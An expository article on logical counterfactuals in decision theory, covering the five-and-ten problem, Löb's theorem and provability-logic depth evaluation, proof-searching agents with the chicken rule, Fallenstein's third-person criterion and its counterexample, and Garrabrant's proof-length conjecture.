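# Logical counterfactuals from proof length, consistency and soundness

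## What is a logical counterfactual, and what is needed to define one?

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if some mathematical or logical fact were different. Ordinary counterfactuals concern events that might have gone differently, as in "If it had rained, the match would have stopped." A logical counterfactual supposes something impossible, such as 7 being even or a fixed computer program returning an output that it does not return. Philosophers call these statements counterpossibles and have their own theories of them. They became a technical subject in decision theory in the 2010s, largely through researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who wanted to define exactly what it means for a program to choose the best of its available actions.

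### A program has only one output

The agent is a program, A(), that returns an action. The universe is a program, U(), that returns a payoff and whose code may call A(). In the simplest example, the five-and-ten problem, A() returns 5 or 10, the value of the banknote it takes, and U() returns the same number as the payoff. Neither program uses randomness. Suppose that A() in fact returns 10.

The question "What would U() have returned if A() had returned 5?" looks ill-defined, even though the obvious answer is 5. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out the problem, which is that a deterministic procedure selects exactly one action. If A() does not return 5, "A()=5" is false in the way that "2+2=5" is false. Editing the code to return 5 would create a different program, and the question is about the original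 one.

An agent seems unable to avoid this question, because to prefer the ten it has to compare taking the ten with taking the five. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises the problem of how to formalize that comparison when an agent that knew enough about itself would see that one of the two scenarios is inconsistent.

Causal decision theory roughly leaves the mathematics alone and imagines a physical change instead. It represents the world as a graph of causes, cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, and sets the action by hand. Soares and Fallenstein object with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the intervention changes one program's move and the other still cooperates with some fixed probability p, then cooperating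 is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p+1, so the method recommends defection whatever p is. Yet one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein would instead vary the algorithm's output, which changes the behavior of every copy at once. They credit this idea to Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Many decision theorists think that defecting against one's copy is rational, and they will feel less need for logical counterfactuals. Anyone who accepts the argument for cooperating must also decide how far a change in A()'s output would spread. If A() had cooperated, an exact copy would have cooperated too. An opponent that does what A() does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, would presumably have changed as well. It is less clear whether the change would extend to a program that never mentions A() and merely tends to agree with it. A definition of logical counterfactuals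 would have to specify which other mathematical facts would change if one of them did.

### Everything follows from a falsehood

The "if … then" of classical logic is useless for defining logical counterfactuals. It makes a conditional true whenever the first part is false or the second part is true. Since A()=5 is false, "if A()=5 then U()=5" and "if A()=5 then U()=1,000,000" are both true.

Moving from truth to proof does not help. Suppose the axioms prove A()≠5. Then they also prove "A()≠5 or U()=1,000,000", because a disjunction follows from either of its halves. Adding the assumption A()=5 rules out the first half, so U()=1,000,000 follows. The same steps prove any conclusion, which is why logicians call the rule the principle of explosion.

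Conditional probability has the same problem. The probability of a payoff given A()=5 is a fraction whose denominator is the probability that A()=5, which is zero for an agent that knows from its own code that it won't output 5. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but its value can still be unreasonable. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible, because a damaged agent would do all sorts of other harmful things. If that is why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

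Still, people judge some of these statements to be better than others. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true by choosing true or false for each of its variables. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast (in time polynomial in the size of the input), and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast. Every problem in NP can be translated quickly into 3SAT, so "if 3SAT were in P, then P would equal NP" sounds right, while "if 3SAT were in P, then P would differ from NP" sounds wrong. We can make these judgments without knowing whether P equals NP. If P and NP are in fact different, then 3SAT is not in P and classical logic counts both conditionals as true, but only the first still sounds right.

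Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example. Even after a proof that P≠NP, it seems reasonable to say that if P equaled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. They add that, because of the principle of explosion, no counterfactual can be more valid than another in a purely formal sense. The good examples presumably appeal because the argument for them makes real use of the supposition. A definition would have to identify a mathematical property that matches this intuition about arguments, if one exists.

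### Proof, consistency and soundness

Most of the formal proposals use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. They consist of the basic laws of zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction for every property the language can express. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Gödel's method assigns each proof a code number, so statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Programs can be coded the same way, so "A() returns 5" is also a sentence of arithmetic.

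The formula □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA-proof of φ", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0=1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and its negation ¬□⊥, usually called Con(PA), means that PA is consistent. Boxes can be nested, so □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency. Benja Fallenstein's forum post *A primer on provability logic* describes how to translate such formulas into arithmetic step by step.

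A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether or not PA proves it. Logicians call these numbers the standard model. PA also has nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, so one can add the false axiom □⊥, the formalized claim that PA is inconsistent, without producing a contradiction. Each model of the resulting theory has an element that satisfies PA's formula for coding a proof of 0=1, but that element is not an ordinary number and does not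 correspond to an actual proof.

Löb's theorem is that PA proves □φ→φ, or "if PA proves φ, then φ", only when it already proves φ itself. This is surprising because PA is sound, so □φ→φ is true for every sentence φ. Together these sentences form the soundness schema, which one can add to PA as new axioms. Gödel's theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥→⊥ is another way of writing Con(PA).

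Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Such a sentence φ satisfies □φ→φ by construction, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to programs that can read each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's design ensures □φ→φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ and the two copies cooperate, although mutual defection would have seemed just as coherent.

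PA does not prove its own consistency, so one can strengthen it by adding a statement of its consistency as an axiom. PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In box notation, this axiom is ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes, so PA+1 adds ¬□⊥ to PA, and PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥ to PA+1. All these axioms are true if PA is sound.

The extra strength of PA+1 matters even for very simple programs. DefectBot always defects, and PA proves that it does. But PA does not prove the sentence "PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent theory would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves the sentence.

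### The depth method

For sentences built only from ⊥, □ and the connectives (and, or, not, if), a mechanical procedure determines which ones PA proves, which ones each PA+n proves, and which are true. It evaluates each sentence at depths 0, 1, 2 and so on. The contradiction ⊥ is false at every depth. The connectives work as usual within each depth. A boxed sentence □φ is true at depth k if φ is true at all smaller depths. Depth 0 has no smaller depths, so every boxed sentence is true there, including □⊥.

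| Sentence | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| Con(PA), or ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □Con(PA) | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true |

There are three rules for reading the table:

- PA proves a sentence if it is true at every depth.
- PA+n proves it if it is true from depth n onward.
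- The sentence is actually true if it is true from some depth onward for good.

Con(PA) fails at depth 0 and holds at every greater depth. So PA neither proves nor refutes it, PA+1 proves it, and it is true. The third row is the sentence "PA proves Con(PA)". It has the same truth value at every depth as the first row, "PA is inconsistent", so PA proves that the two are equivalent, i.e. that PA proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second theorem, in a form that PA itself can prove.

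Löb's theorem also follows, at least for sentences of this kind. Suppose □φ→φ is true at every depth. At depth 0, □φ is automatically true, so φ is true there. Then □φ is true at depth 1, so φ is too, and repeating this step shows that φ is true at every depth.

Two results connect this simple table to arithmetic. The first concerns GL, the modal logic of provability, named after Gödel and Löb. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold throughout a certain class of finite branching diagrams of "worlds". For a sentence without variables, only a world's height in the diagram matters, so the branches collapse into a single line of depths. The second result is that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its arithmetical translations. In arithmetical terms, depth k describes a model in which PA+k is inconsistent while every weaker theory in the series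 is consistent. At depth 0, the inconsistent theory is PA itself.

The third rule also requires the values to eventually settle, and they do. The forum post *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* gives a short proof. Once φ has failed at some depth, □φ is false at every greater depth, so a boxed sentence changes its value at most once, and a combination of finitely many boxed sentences can change only finitely often. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, derives the same result from the theorem that every variable-free sentence is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so forth. Once the value has settled at some depth n, PA+n proves either the sentence or its negation, and whichever it proves is true because PA+n is sound.

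The method also works for a sentence that refers to itself, provided it does so only inside a box. The truth value of a box at depth k depends only on smaller depths, so the evaluation is never circular. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works through Gödel's sentence, p, which holds exactly when PA does not prove p. At depth 0 the box is true, so p is false. From depth 1 onward the box is false, because p failed at depth 0, so p is true. These truth values match the row for Con(PA), so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

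Some sentences settle late, such as those about a search for proofs in PA+100, which, unlike a search in PA, changes its answer only after depth 100, if at all. This explains the result in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a post about an agent that acts on proofs about its own payoff. If the universe program contains a predictor that uses PA+100, the predictor can fail to predict what the agent does, even though PA+100 has correct axioms that PA lacks.

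### The agent's question and the observer's question

Fallenstein's post *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes two ways of asking what would have happened if A() had returned something else. The agent uses first-person counterfactuals while it is still choosing, and it needs them to act at all. Somebody judging the agent, perhaps long afterward, uses third-person counterfactuals. A theorist needs these to say that the agent acted well, for instance when proving that some decision procedure is optimal.

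Each can serve as raw material for the other. Given a good third-person notion, one can write an agent that rates its own actions by it, and given a first-person notion, one can try applying it to other programs. The second conversion is riskier than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some action implies the outcome. When an agent runs this procedure on itself, it gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable. Now apply it to a program that always returns Low, where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med. By explosion PA then proves that if it returns Med the payoff is 3, and the procedure may recommend Med. (Such proofs are spurious, in the jargon, and some agents follow a "chicken rule" designed to block them.)

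The observer also tends to know more. An observer who has watched A() return 10 can no longer treat A()=5 as an open possibility, and one who accepts Con(PA) has a fact that an agent restricted to proofs in PA lacks. But the observer's verdict does not affect what the agent does, whereas the agent's own opinion of the five-dollar note helps determine whether the agent takes it. A theorist can avoid the third-person question by asking whether a *different program* would have done better in the same universe. Fallenstein and colleagues asked this question for their first optimality theorem because it seemed easier to reason about, but answering it leaves open whether the original program should have acted differently.

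### Is consistency enough?

The depth method suggests an answer. When FairBot plays DefectBot, it cooperates if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, so this condition is equivalent to □⊥. FairBot therefore cooperates at depth 0 and defects at every later depth. In reality it defects and gets 1. But the sentence "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", though false, is consistent with PA. In every model of PA where it holds, FairBot gets the victim's payoff of 0, because DefectBot still defects. This is surely what would have happened if FairBot had cooperated.

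*Third-person counterfactuals* turns the idea into a definition, under which an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and PA does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The models of PA serve as what the post calls "impossible possible worlds". The definition avoids wrong answers from explosion because it gives no answer when PA refutes the action. For the program that always returns Low, it gives no answer about Med, which is at least better than a wrong one. In other cases, according to the post, the definition returns an answer that seems intuitively mistaken.

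The FairBot example already shows a problem with relying on consistency, which keeps other actions available only if the axioms are weak enough. PA does not refute the claim that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, but PA+1 does, so adding a single true axiom removes the counterfactual. The same problem arises for every program whose behavior reduces to a sentence that the depth method can handle. The claim that it takes any other action than its actual one is true at only finitely many depths, and some PA+n refutes it.

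Worse, FairBot cooperates only at depth 0, where PA is inconsistent. That did no harm here, because DefectBot's behavior does not depend on whether PA is consistent. If the payoff did depend on it, the "impossible possible world" would change both the agent's action and the consistency of arithmetic, and it is far from clear that the second change belongs in an answer to "what if the agent had acted differently?". This leaves open whether consistency with the axioms settles what a false supposition would lead to, or whether a correct logical counterfactual needs something more, such as a short proof from the supposition to the consequence, or axioms that assert the soundness of PA.

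## Is it enough that an action is consistent with the axioms?

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs has a practical reason to keep its actions consistent with its axioms. If the axioms refute an action, they also prove that the action leads to every payoff, and the agent may act on whichever proof it finds first. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed an agent that keeps all its actions consistent with the axioms, and Fallenstein's definition of logical counterfactuals is based on the same idea. The definition gives sensible answers in many simple cases, but in at least one case it gives a definite wrong answer that adding true axioms does not correct.

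### An agent that acts on proofs

The basic agent has its own source code and that of U(). For each action a, it searches for a PA-proof of "if A()=a then U()=u" and keeps the first payoff u it finds. It then takes the action with the highest payoff found. The agent doesn't need to be told where its own code appears in U(), because a proof of what follows from A()=a applies to every copy, including differently written programs that PA proves equivalent to A().

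A search for a proof that does not exist would never end, so the designers give the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. Soares and Fallenstein find this forgivable because they want a definition of "the best action" rather than a practical algorithm.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if A()=5 then U()=5" and "if A()=10 then U()=10" directly from the code of U(). An agent that found these two proofs would take the ten. But Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how it can end up with the five. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the approach of Dai and Yudkowsky that these agents formalize.) The argument uses Löb's theorem:

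1. PA proves "if A()=5 then U()=5", and PA also proves that the agent finds this proof.
2. Now reason inside PA, and suppose that PA proves A()=5. Then PA also proves A()≠10, because the program has only one output.
3. By explosion, PA then proves "if A()=10 then U()=0".
4. If the agent finds this proof before any other proof about the ten, it compares a payoff of 5 with a payoff of 0 and takes the five.
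5. So PA proves □(A()=5)→A()=5. By Löb's theorem PA proves A()=5, and since PA is sound, the agent really does take the five.

The agent has proved "If A()=10 then U()=0", which is true on the classical reading because the agent does not take the ten. But the agent does not take the ten only because it proved that sentence. The proof is spurious because it relies on a refutation of A()=10 and does not use what U() returns when the agent takes the ten.

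Steps 1 and 4 need PA to prove that the agent *finds* one proof before any competing proof, not just that the proof exists, and this requires information about the order of the search. If those steps were always available, the same argument with the banknotes swapped would prove A()=10, and PA would be inconsistent. So the failure depends on what the agent can prove about its own search.

The agent could trust the shorter of two conflicting proofs, but Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to the simplest version of that idea. Nesov's solution was to prevent the spurious proofs from existing.

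### Playing chicken

Nesov's rule tells the agent to do whatever it can prove it won't do. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, makes it the first step of the algorithm:

1. If PA proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A()=a then U()=u". Give up if some action has no such payoff.
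3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

If PA is sound, the agent never uses step 1, because a proof of A()≠a would make it take a, and the theorem would be false. But having the step in the code ensures that PA refutes none of the actions. PA therefore cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action, because the two theorems together would refute that action.

Slepnev applies the algorithm to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always holds 1,000. In the program, the prediction is another call to A(), so PA proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields 42, the two theorems about one box would together imply that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make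 the agent take one box, so PA would be unsound. Assuming PA is sound, the agent therefore finds only the intended payoffs and takes one box.

Slepnev's post originally said that such a proof would make the axioms inconsistent, and a reader's correction changed this to "unsound". The difference matters for an agent that uses PA plus the false but consistent axiom □⊥ and tests action 1 before action 2. Its theory proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that it refutes action 1. It therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 under the chicken rule and does not take action 2. In reality the theory does not refute action 1, so the first test fails. But it does refute action 2, so the agent takes action 2 whatever the payoffs are.

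Soares and Fallenstein's agent does not need a separate rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one. If PA refutes some action, then by explosion PA proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops at the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent cannot return the refuted action, so it must return another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and it gets that outcome.

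Some spurious proofs can survive this procedure. Fallenstein pointed this out in a comment on the version of the agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, by Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it (2017). If the agent tests the ten before the five, PA proves that it takes the ten, and so also proves that taking the five would yield a payoff of 10. This spurious proof does no harm, because the agent already has the best payoff. Fallenstein concluded that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

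Benson-Tilsen is still uneasy about the chicken rule. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule from its code if it could. The rule is also harder to state for an agent that uses probabilities. Abram Demski, commenting on cousin_it's post, says it would at least keep such an agent from dividing by zero when it conditions on an action. But Benson-Tilsen points out that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, a rule of taking any action with probability zero may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

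### Why simple agents have to play chicken

Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts what an agent without an explicit chicken rule will do. It applies when the payoff depends only on the action and PA proves the true payoff of each action. For each action, the agent uses its oracle to test a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order, and stores the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

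For each action, the agent always stores either the true payoff or the payoff it tests first. If PA proves any false payoff for an action, PA refutes the action, because it also proves the true payoff. It then proves every payoff for that action, including the one the agent tests first, so the agent stores that one.

With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first-tested payoff of the better action is lower than both the first-tested payoff and the true payoff of the worse action. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. The five's first-tested and true payoffs are both 5, which is more than 0, so the agent takes the five, as in the derivation above. If it had tested 7 first for the ten, it would have taken the ten, because the five's true payoff is less than 7.

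To handle more actions, we say that one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tested payoff both exceed the other's first-tested payoff. Benson-Tilsen calls an action safe if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and is not dominated by any action with a lower true payoff. There is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it. The proof uses Löb's theorem to show that if the agent took an unsafe action, PA would prove that the agent didn't take it.

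This leads to a corollary titled "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win". Suppose the agent starts every list with an infinite payoff, or with the highest possible payoff if there is one. If the first payoff is infinite, PA can prove that an action yields it only by refuting the action, and the agent would then take the refuted action. This is another form of the chicken rule, and it guarantees the best payoff.

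No other choice of first-tested payoffs does. Suppose action A has the lowest first-tested payoff, and that payoff is below some possible payoff y. If another action B really pays y, then B dominates A, and the agent would refuse A even if A paid a thousand times as much.

The corollary is narrower than its title suggests. It compares search orders only for an agent that has an oracle and knows its own search order, and it requires a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the true payoffs in advance. An agent with a lucky search order will do just as well on a particular problem. Benson-Tilsen presents the result as "some small evidence" that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

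### Fallenstein's criterion

*Third-person counterfactuals* gives an observer a similar safeguard, for agents and universes describable in provability logic. Let A1, A2, … stand for the agent's possible actions, and U1, U2, … for the outcomes, from best to worst. The definition requires PA to prove that exactly one action and exactly one outcome occur. Action i then leads to outcome j if PA proves Ai→Uj and does not prove ¬Ai.

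For each action there are three possible verdicts:

- **An answer.** PA does not refute the action and proves that it leads to one particular outcome.
- **Not enough counterfactuals.** PA refutes the action, so no model of PA contains it.
- **Ambiguous counterfactuals.** PA does not prove any outcome from the action, which therefore has different outcomes in different models.

There is a definite answer to what would happen if FairBot cooperated with DefectBot. The answer is ambiguous for a program that always chooses action 1 in a universe where the payoff is high if PA is consistent and low if it is not. PA cannot prove which payoff the program gets, although the program actually gets the high one.

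Whether the criterion gives an answer at all can depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the order of two lines of code. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent that looks for the best outcome first actually takes the ten regardless of which banknote it tests first. If it tests the ten first, PA refutes the five and there are not enough counterfactuals. If it tests the five first, that test succeeds automatically at depth 0, so the agent takes the five at that depth and the ten at later depths. PA therefore does not refute the five, and the criterion gives the correct payoff of 5.

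Fallenstein calls an agent and a universe *fully informative* if every action gets an answer. In that case, the agent is optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it took. The agent that searches from best to worst is then always optimal, because it cannot find a proof of any outcome better than the best available one, and it stops as soon as it finds a proof of that one. Fallenstein admits that the result is rather trivial, and also defines a slightly weaker condition, "sufficiently informative". This covers cases like the agent that tests the ten first, where PA refutes an action but some action provably leads to the best outcome.

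The criterion distinguishes imagining another action from imagining another program. For any given program, we can build a universe that punishes whoever acts as that program does and rewards everyone else. The program does badly there, and a very simple program could do better. But the original program could not have done better by acting differently, because its action would still have matched its own and been punished. Proofs about the program's own action lead to this conclusion, which seems right.

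### A definite wrong answer

Fallenstein then found a universe in which every action gets an answer and one of the answers looks wrong. There are two actions and three payoffs. Action 2 always gives the middle payoff. Action 1 gives the best payoff, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst:

- Best ↔ A1∧¬□¬A1
- Middle ↔ A2
- Worst ↔ A1∧□¬A1

(Fallenstein's original text misprints the last line by repeating the condition for the best payoff. The description in words and the proof both require the version given here.)

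Intuitively, the agent should take action 1. If it does, it gets the best payoff, and PA does not prove that it takes a different action, because PA is sound. A program that always takes action 1, for example, gets the best payoff.

Now consider the agent that searches PA for proofs about the best payoff, then the middle, then the worst, testing action 1 before action 2 each time. We can use the depth method to work out what it does.

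| Depth | First successful test | Action taken | □¬A1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1→Best | 1 | true | worst |
| 1 | A2→Best | 2 | false | middle |
| 2 and later | A2→Middle | 2 | false | middle |

At depth 0 every box is true, so the agent takes action 1 but gets the worst payoff. The tests at depth 1 depend on depth 0, where A1→Best is false and A2→Best is true only because the agent does not take action 2. From depth 2 onward the test for A2→Best fails too, and the first sentence in the search that holds at every smaller depth is A2→Middle. So in reality the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle payoff.

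Fallenstein proves the result with Löb's theorem instead. The key lemma is that PA proves A1→□¬A1: if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive the lemma in PA from the assumption that PA proves it:

1. Assume that PA proves A1→□¬A1, and assume A1.
2. By the definition of the worst payoff, PA proves A1→Worst.
3. PA proves A2→Middle from the definition of the universe, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. Since it took action 1, it must have stopped earlier, at a proof of A1→Best or of A1→Middle.
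4. The payoffs exclude each other. PA therefore proves two incompatible consequences of A1, and so it proves ¬A1.

This proves the lemma, and A1→Worst follows from it. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove a falsehood, so the agent takes action 2.

PA proves A1→Worst and does not refute A1, which holds at depth 0. It also proves A2→Middle without refuting A2. The case is therefore fully informative. Under the criterion, action 1 leads to the worst payoff, and the agent counts as optimal because it avoided that action.

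Every agent fails on some problem, but this failure is more troubling because an observer has no warning of it. When the counterfactuals are ambiguous, the observer can see that PA may be too weak to find the best action. Here the criterion returns a single answer for each action, and a theorem certifies the agent's choice.

A defender of the criterion could reply that perhaps the worst payoff really would have followed, because the agent's code takes action 1 only if certain proofs exist, and if they existed, PA would also refute action 1. But the condition □¬A1 works like a prediction, and there are two natural ways to treat a prediction when imagining a different action. One can hold it fixed, in which case PA still does not refute action 1. Or one can let it change with the action, as one would for an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, in which case PA should not refute action 1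 when the agent takes it. Both ways lead to the best payoff. To get the worst payoff, one has to imagine that the different action made a sound proof system prove falsehoods.

The chicken rule causes this. It keeps an action consistent with PA by making the agent take the action in models where PA "proves" that it won't. If the agent has an explicit chicken rule, an action it doesn't take in reality may occur only in such models. The best-first search has the same effect here without the explicit rule. A universe whose payoffs depend on what PA proves about the agent can then lower the agent's payoff because of a false theorem that exists only in those models.

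### Adding true axioms

PA is inconsistent at depth 0, and PA+1 rules that depth out, so stronger axioms seem like a promising repair. They have helped before. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second test lets PrudentBot exploit programs that always cooperate. If PrudentBot used plain PA for that test, it could not cooperate with its own copy, because proving that the copy defects against DefectBot requires the consistency of PA.

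Fallenstein and colleagues also proved that, when PA proves that the payoff depends only on the action, a proof-based agent using a strong enough PA+n gets the best attainable payoff. A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* therefore proposed letting the criterion use any true axiom φ expressible in provability logic without variables. Under this proposal, action i would lead to outcome j if, for some such φ, PA proves φ→(Ai→Uj) but not φ→¬Ai. The reply suggested that axioms stating the consistency of PA, PA+1 and so on would be enough.

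The proposal resolves some ambiguous cases. For example, with PA+1 as the theory, the program that always takes action 1 in the universe that rewards consistency gets its correct, high payoff. Nobody in the discussion tested the proposal on Fallenstein's counterexample, so the calculations below are an independent check and not published results.

With no extra axiom, PA gives the same wrong answer as before. PA+1 and every stronger PA+n refute action 1, which the agent takes only at depth 0, so they give no answer. No other choice of φ helps, because PA already proves A1→Worst and adding an axiom never removes a theorem. If PA plus φ also proved A1→Best, it would prove that action 1 leads to two incompatible payoffs, and so refute action 1. Every extension of PA, whether or not its axioms can be written in provability logic, therefore either repeats the wrong answer or refutes action 1 and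 gives no answer.

Allowing *any* true φ also creates a problem. An example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, in which the opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0=1, and the agent cooperates only if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates.

| Depth | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 2 and later | defects | defects | 1 |

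Under PA, the payoff if the agent had cooperated could be 2 or 0. PA+1 leaves only depth 1 as a case of cooperation, so the payoff is 0, which is sensible because the opponent really defects. But the sentence "PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent" is also true, and using it as the added axiom instead rules out depth 1 and keeps depth 0, so the payoff is 2. Both payoffs then count as correct for the same action under the proposal. The proposal therefore needs to be restricted to the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, which avoids the conflict because each theory rules out the lowest remaining depth and none can bring an earlier one back.

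One can also strengthen only the agent's axioms, so that the agent in Fallenstein's example searches for proofs in PA+1 while the payoff still depends on whether PA refutes action 1. At depths 0 and 1, PA+1 is inconsistent, so the agent's first test succeeds and it takes action 1. At depth 0 it gets the worst payoff. At depth 1, PA no longer refutes action 1, because the agent took it at depth 0, so the agent gets the best payoff. From then on PA+1 proves A1→Best, and the agent takes action 1 in reality.

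But the payoff can itself depend on whether PA+1 refutes action 1. In that case, the agent takes action 1 at depths 0 and 1, gets the worst payoff at both, and takes action 2 from depth 2 onward. PA+1 then gives the wrong answer about action 1, and PA+2 gives no answer.

Every modal agent eventually loses its counterfactuals, as FairBot did. Since there are finitely many actions, there is a single n for which PA+n proves that the agent takes none of the actions except its actual one. From that n on, the criterion gives the consequences of only the actual action.

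For each action the agent doesn't take, there is a k such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, then PA+k is inconsistent". So under this criterion, we cannot suppose a different action without also supposing a false theorem.

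## Does the shorter proof point to the right consequence?

Fallenstein's criterion gives no answer about an action that PA refutes, no matter how long the refutation is. Perhaps the length should count. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem A() does a long calculation and then takes the ten. PA proves "if A()=5 then U()=5" in a few lines, because the payoff can be read off the code of U(). To prove "if A()=5 then U()=10", PA has to refute A()=5, presumably by following the whole calculation, and then use explosion. So the sensible conditional has a much shorter proof than the silly one. Scott Garrabrant conjectured at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute decision theory workshop in May 2015 that a large difference in length always favors the right consequence.

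### Garrabrant's conjecture

Let φ and ψ be any two sentences. According to the conjecture, if the shortest proof of φ→ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ→¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. In the example, φ is A()=5 and ψ is U()=5.

Most people at the workshop thought this conjecture couldn't be right. They tried many times to find a good counterexample, failed, and started calling it "the trolljecture". Garrabrant then published it, deliberately leaving three of its terms undefined.

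"Legitimate counterfactual consequence" has no definition because a definition would solve the problem. Garrabrant explains the term with examples, such as the one about 3SAT and P=NP. In another example, from Newcomb's problem, "the closed box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", whether or not the speaker takes both. A counterexample therefore has to appeal to intuition, using a pair of sentences for which the proof lengths favor ψ although people agree that ψ is the wrong consequence.

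One could make "much shorter" precise by choosing a computable function f and counting a proof of length m as much shorter than any proof longer than f(m). But if the conjecture claimed only that *some* f works, no single pair of sentences could refute it, because a defender could always switch to a faster-growing f. Garrabrant wanted one pair to be enough, and suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample.

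Garrabrant also left the choice of proof system open. PA might not prove φ→¬ψ while a stronger system proves it very quickly, and this quick proof might be the reason ψ seems wrong. Garrabrant did not want such a case to count against the conjecture.

The conjecture offers a sufficient condition, not a definition. If A() is the program "return 10", PA has a very short proof that A()≠5. Every conditional that starts from A()=5 then has a short proof too, so the conjecture doesn't identify the right consequence.

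A commenter gave an arithmetical example to show that the converse is false. Suppose that 52×63 were 3126 (it is really 3276). Subtracting 63 gives 51×63=3063, which sounds like the right consequence. But the opposite conclusion also has a short proof, because multiplying 51 by 63 directly gives 3213. So a consequence can seem legitimate even though its proof is not much shorter than the rival proof.

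The commenter contrasted this with the claim that some map needs five colors, which the four-color theorem rules out. That claim also follows quickly from the mistaken multiplication, by explosion, but it doesn't seem to be a counterfactual consequence of it. The conjecture excludes the claim only because it compares the lengths of two proofs, and the opposite claim follows just as quickly. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later post, describes the conjecture as one of the first attempts at defining counterfactuals but mentions only a short proof of φ→ψ, without the comparison. Taken literally, that version would make the five-color map a counterfactual consequence of the mistaken multiplication.

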